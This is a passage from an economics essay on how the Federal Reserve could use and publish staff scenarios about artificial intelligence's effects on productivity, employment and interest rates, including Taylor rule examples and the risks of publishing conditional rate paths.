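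Anyone who looks for encouraging stories about a new technology will find some, and companies with bad experiences are less eager to tell the Fed about them. Greenspan's anecdotes look prescient partly because he turned out to be right. But his method was sounder than just collecting anecdotes, because he used them to explain a contradiction between profits, prices and productivity. Similar evidence today might come from an industry that uses AI heavily, where pay keeps rising quickly but price increases slow and profits hold up. If many service industries showed that pattern while official productivity figures stayed weak, the FOMC would have good reason to doubt the figures.

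### What scenarios can add

Scenarios can show the FOMC which distinctions matter for interest rates. In the Taylor rule example, the rule gives a rate of 4 percent for both a boom with shared gains and structural displacement, so the committee would not have to tell them apart before setting the rate. It would need to know whether unemployment reflected slack or structural change, and could ask the staff to put more effort into data on vacancies and job-finding.

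Officials can also use scenarios to decide in advance what they would do. They might agree, for example, that a rise of half a percentage point in unemployment within three months would justify a rate cut if vacancies were falling in most industries. Agreeing on this beforehand is easier than doing so during a stock market crash.

The FOMC can't learn from any scenario which outcome is under way or how likely each one is. If the staff assume the Taylor rule in every scenario, they also can't learn whether a different policy would have been better. To find out, they would have to run each scenario under several rules and compare inflation and unemployment. Herbst and colleagues cite recent work by Cairó and others, who propose a framework for using scenarios to assess policy strategies this way.

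### Should the Fed publish them?

Herbst and colleagues mention several prominent economists who want central banks to make more use of scenarios in public, including former Fed chairman Ben Bernanke, David Wessel of the Brookings Institution, and Michael Bordo, Andrew Levin and Mickey Levy. Unlike a single forecast, a set of scenarios with interest rates can show people how the central bank would respond to surprises as well as what it expects. If investors know that the FOMC would cut rates sharply in a bust, long-term rates can fall as soon as share prices do, and borrowers get some relief before the committee meets. Publishing the scenarios would also let outside economists find mistakes in the staff's assumptions while the FOMC could still address them. Sweden's central bank already publishes alternative scenarios that include paths for its policy rate.

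The main risk is that people treat a conditional path as a promise. If the Fed published a bust scenario with rates near zero and a real bust came with inflation at 3.5 percent, the committee might have to disappoint investors at the worst moment by keeping rates higher. Greenspan worried about losing the freedom to change course and was famous for his opaque statements. Even so, the Atlantic Council's *The Greenspan legacy* notes that under him the Fed began in 1994 to announce its rate decisions right after meetings. Warsh declined to submit his own projection in June and may share some of Greenspan's reluctance.

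Politicians could also quote whichever scenario had the interest rates they wanted. Staff who knew their work would be published within days might avoid writing an alarming scenario about a few large technology companies, just when the FOMC most needed to see it.

The fear that a published crash scenario would cause a crash is less convincing. The Fed's yearly stress tests of banks include a steep fall in share prices, and investors don't take it as a prediction.

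Delaying publication would address much of the worry about candor. The Fed could release the staff's AI scenarios six months or a year after the FOMC had seen them, with the assumed interest-rate rule and a clear statement that the scenarios were not the committee's plans. Readers could then check the reasoning against recent events instead of waiting until about 2032.
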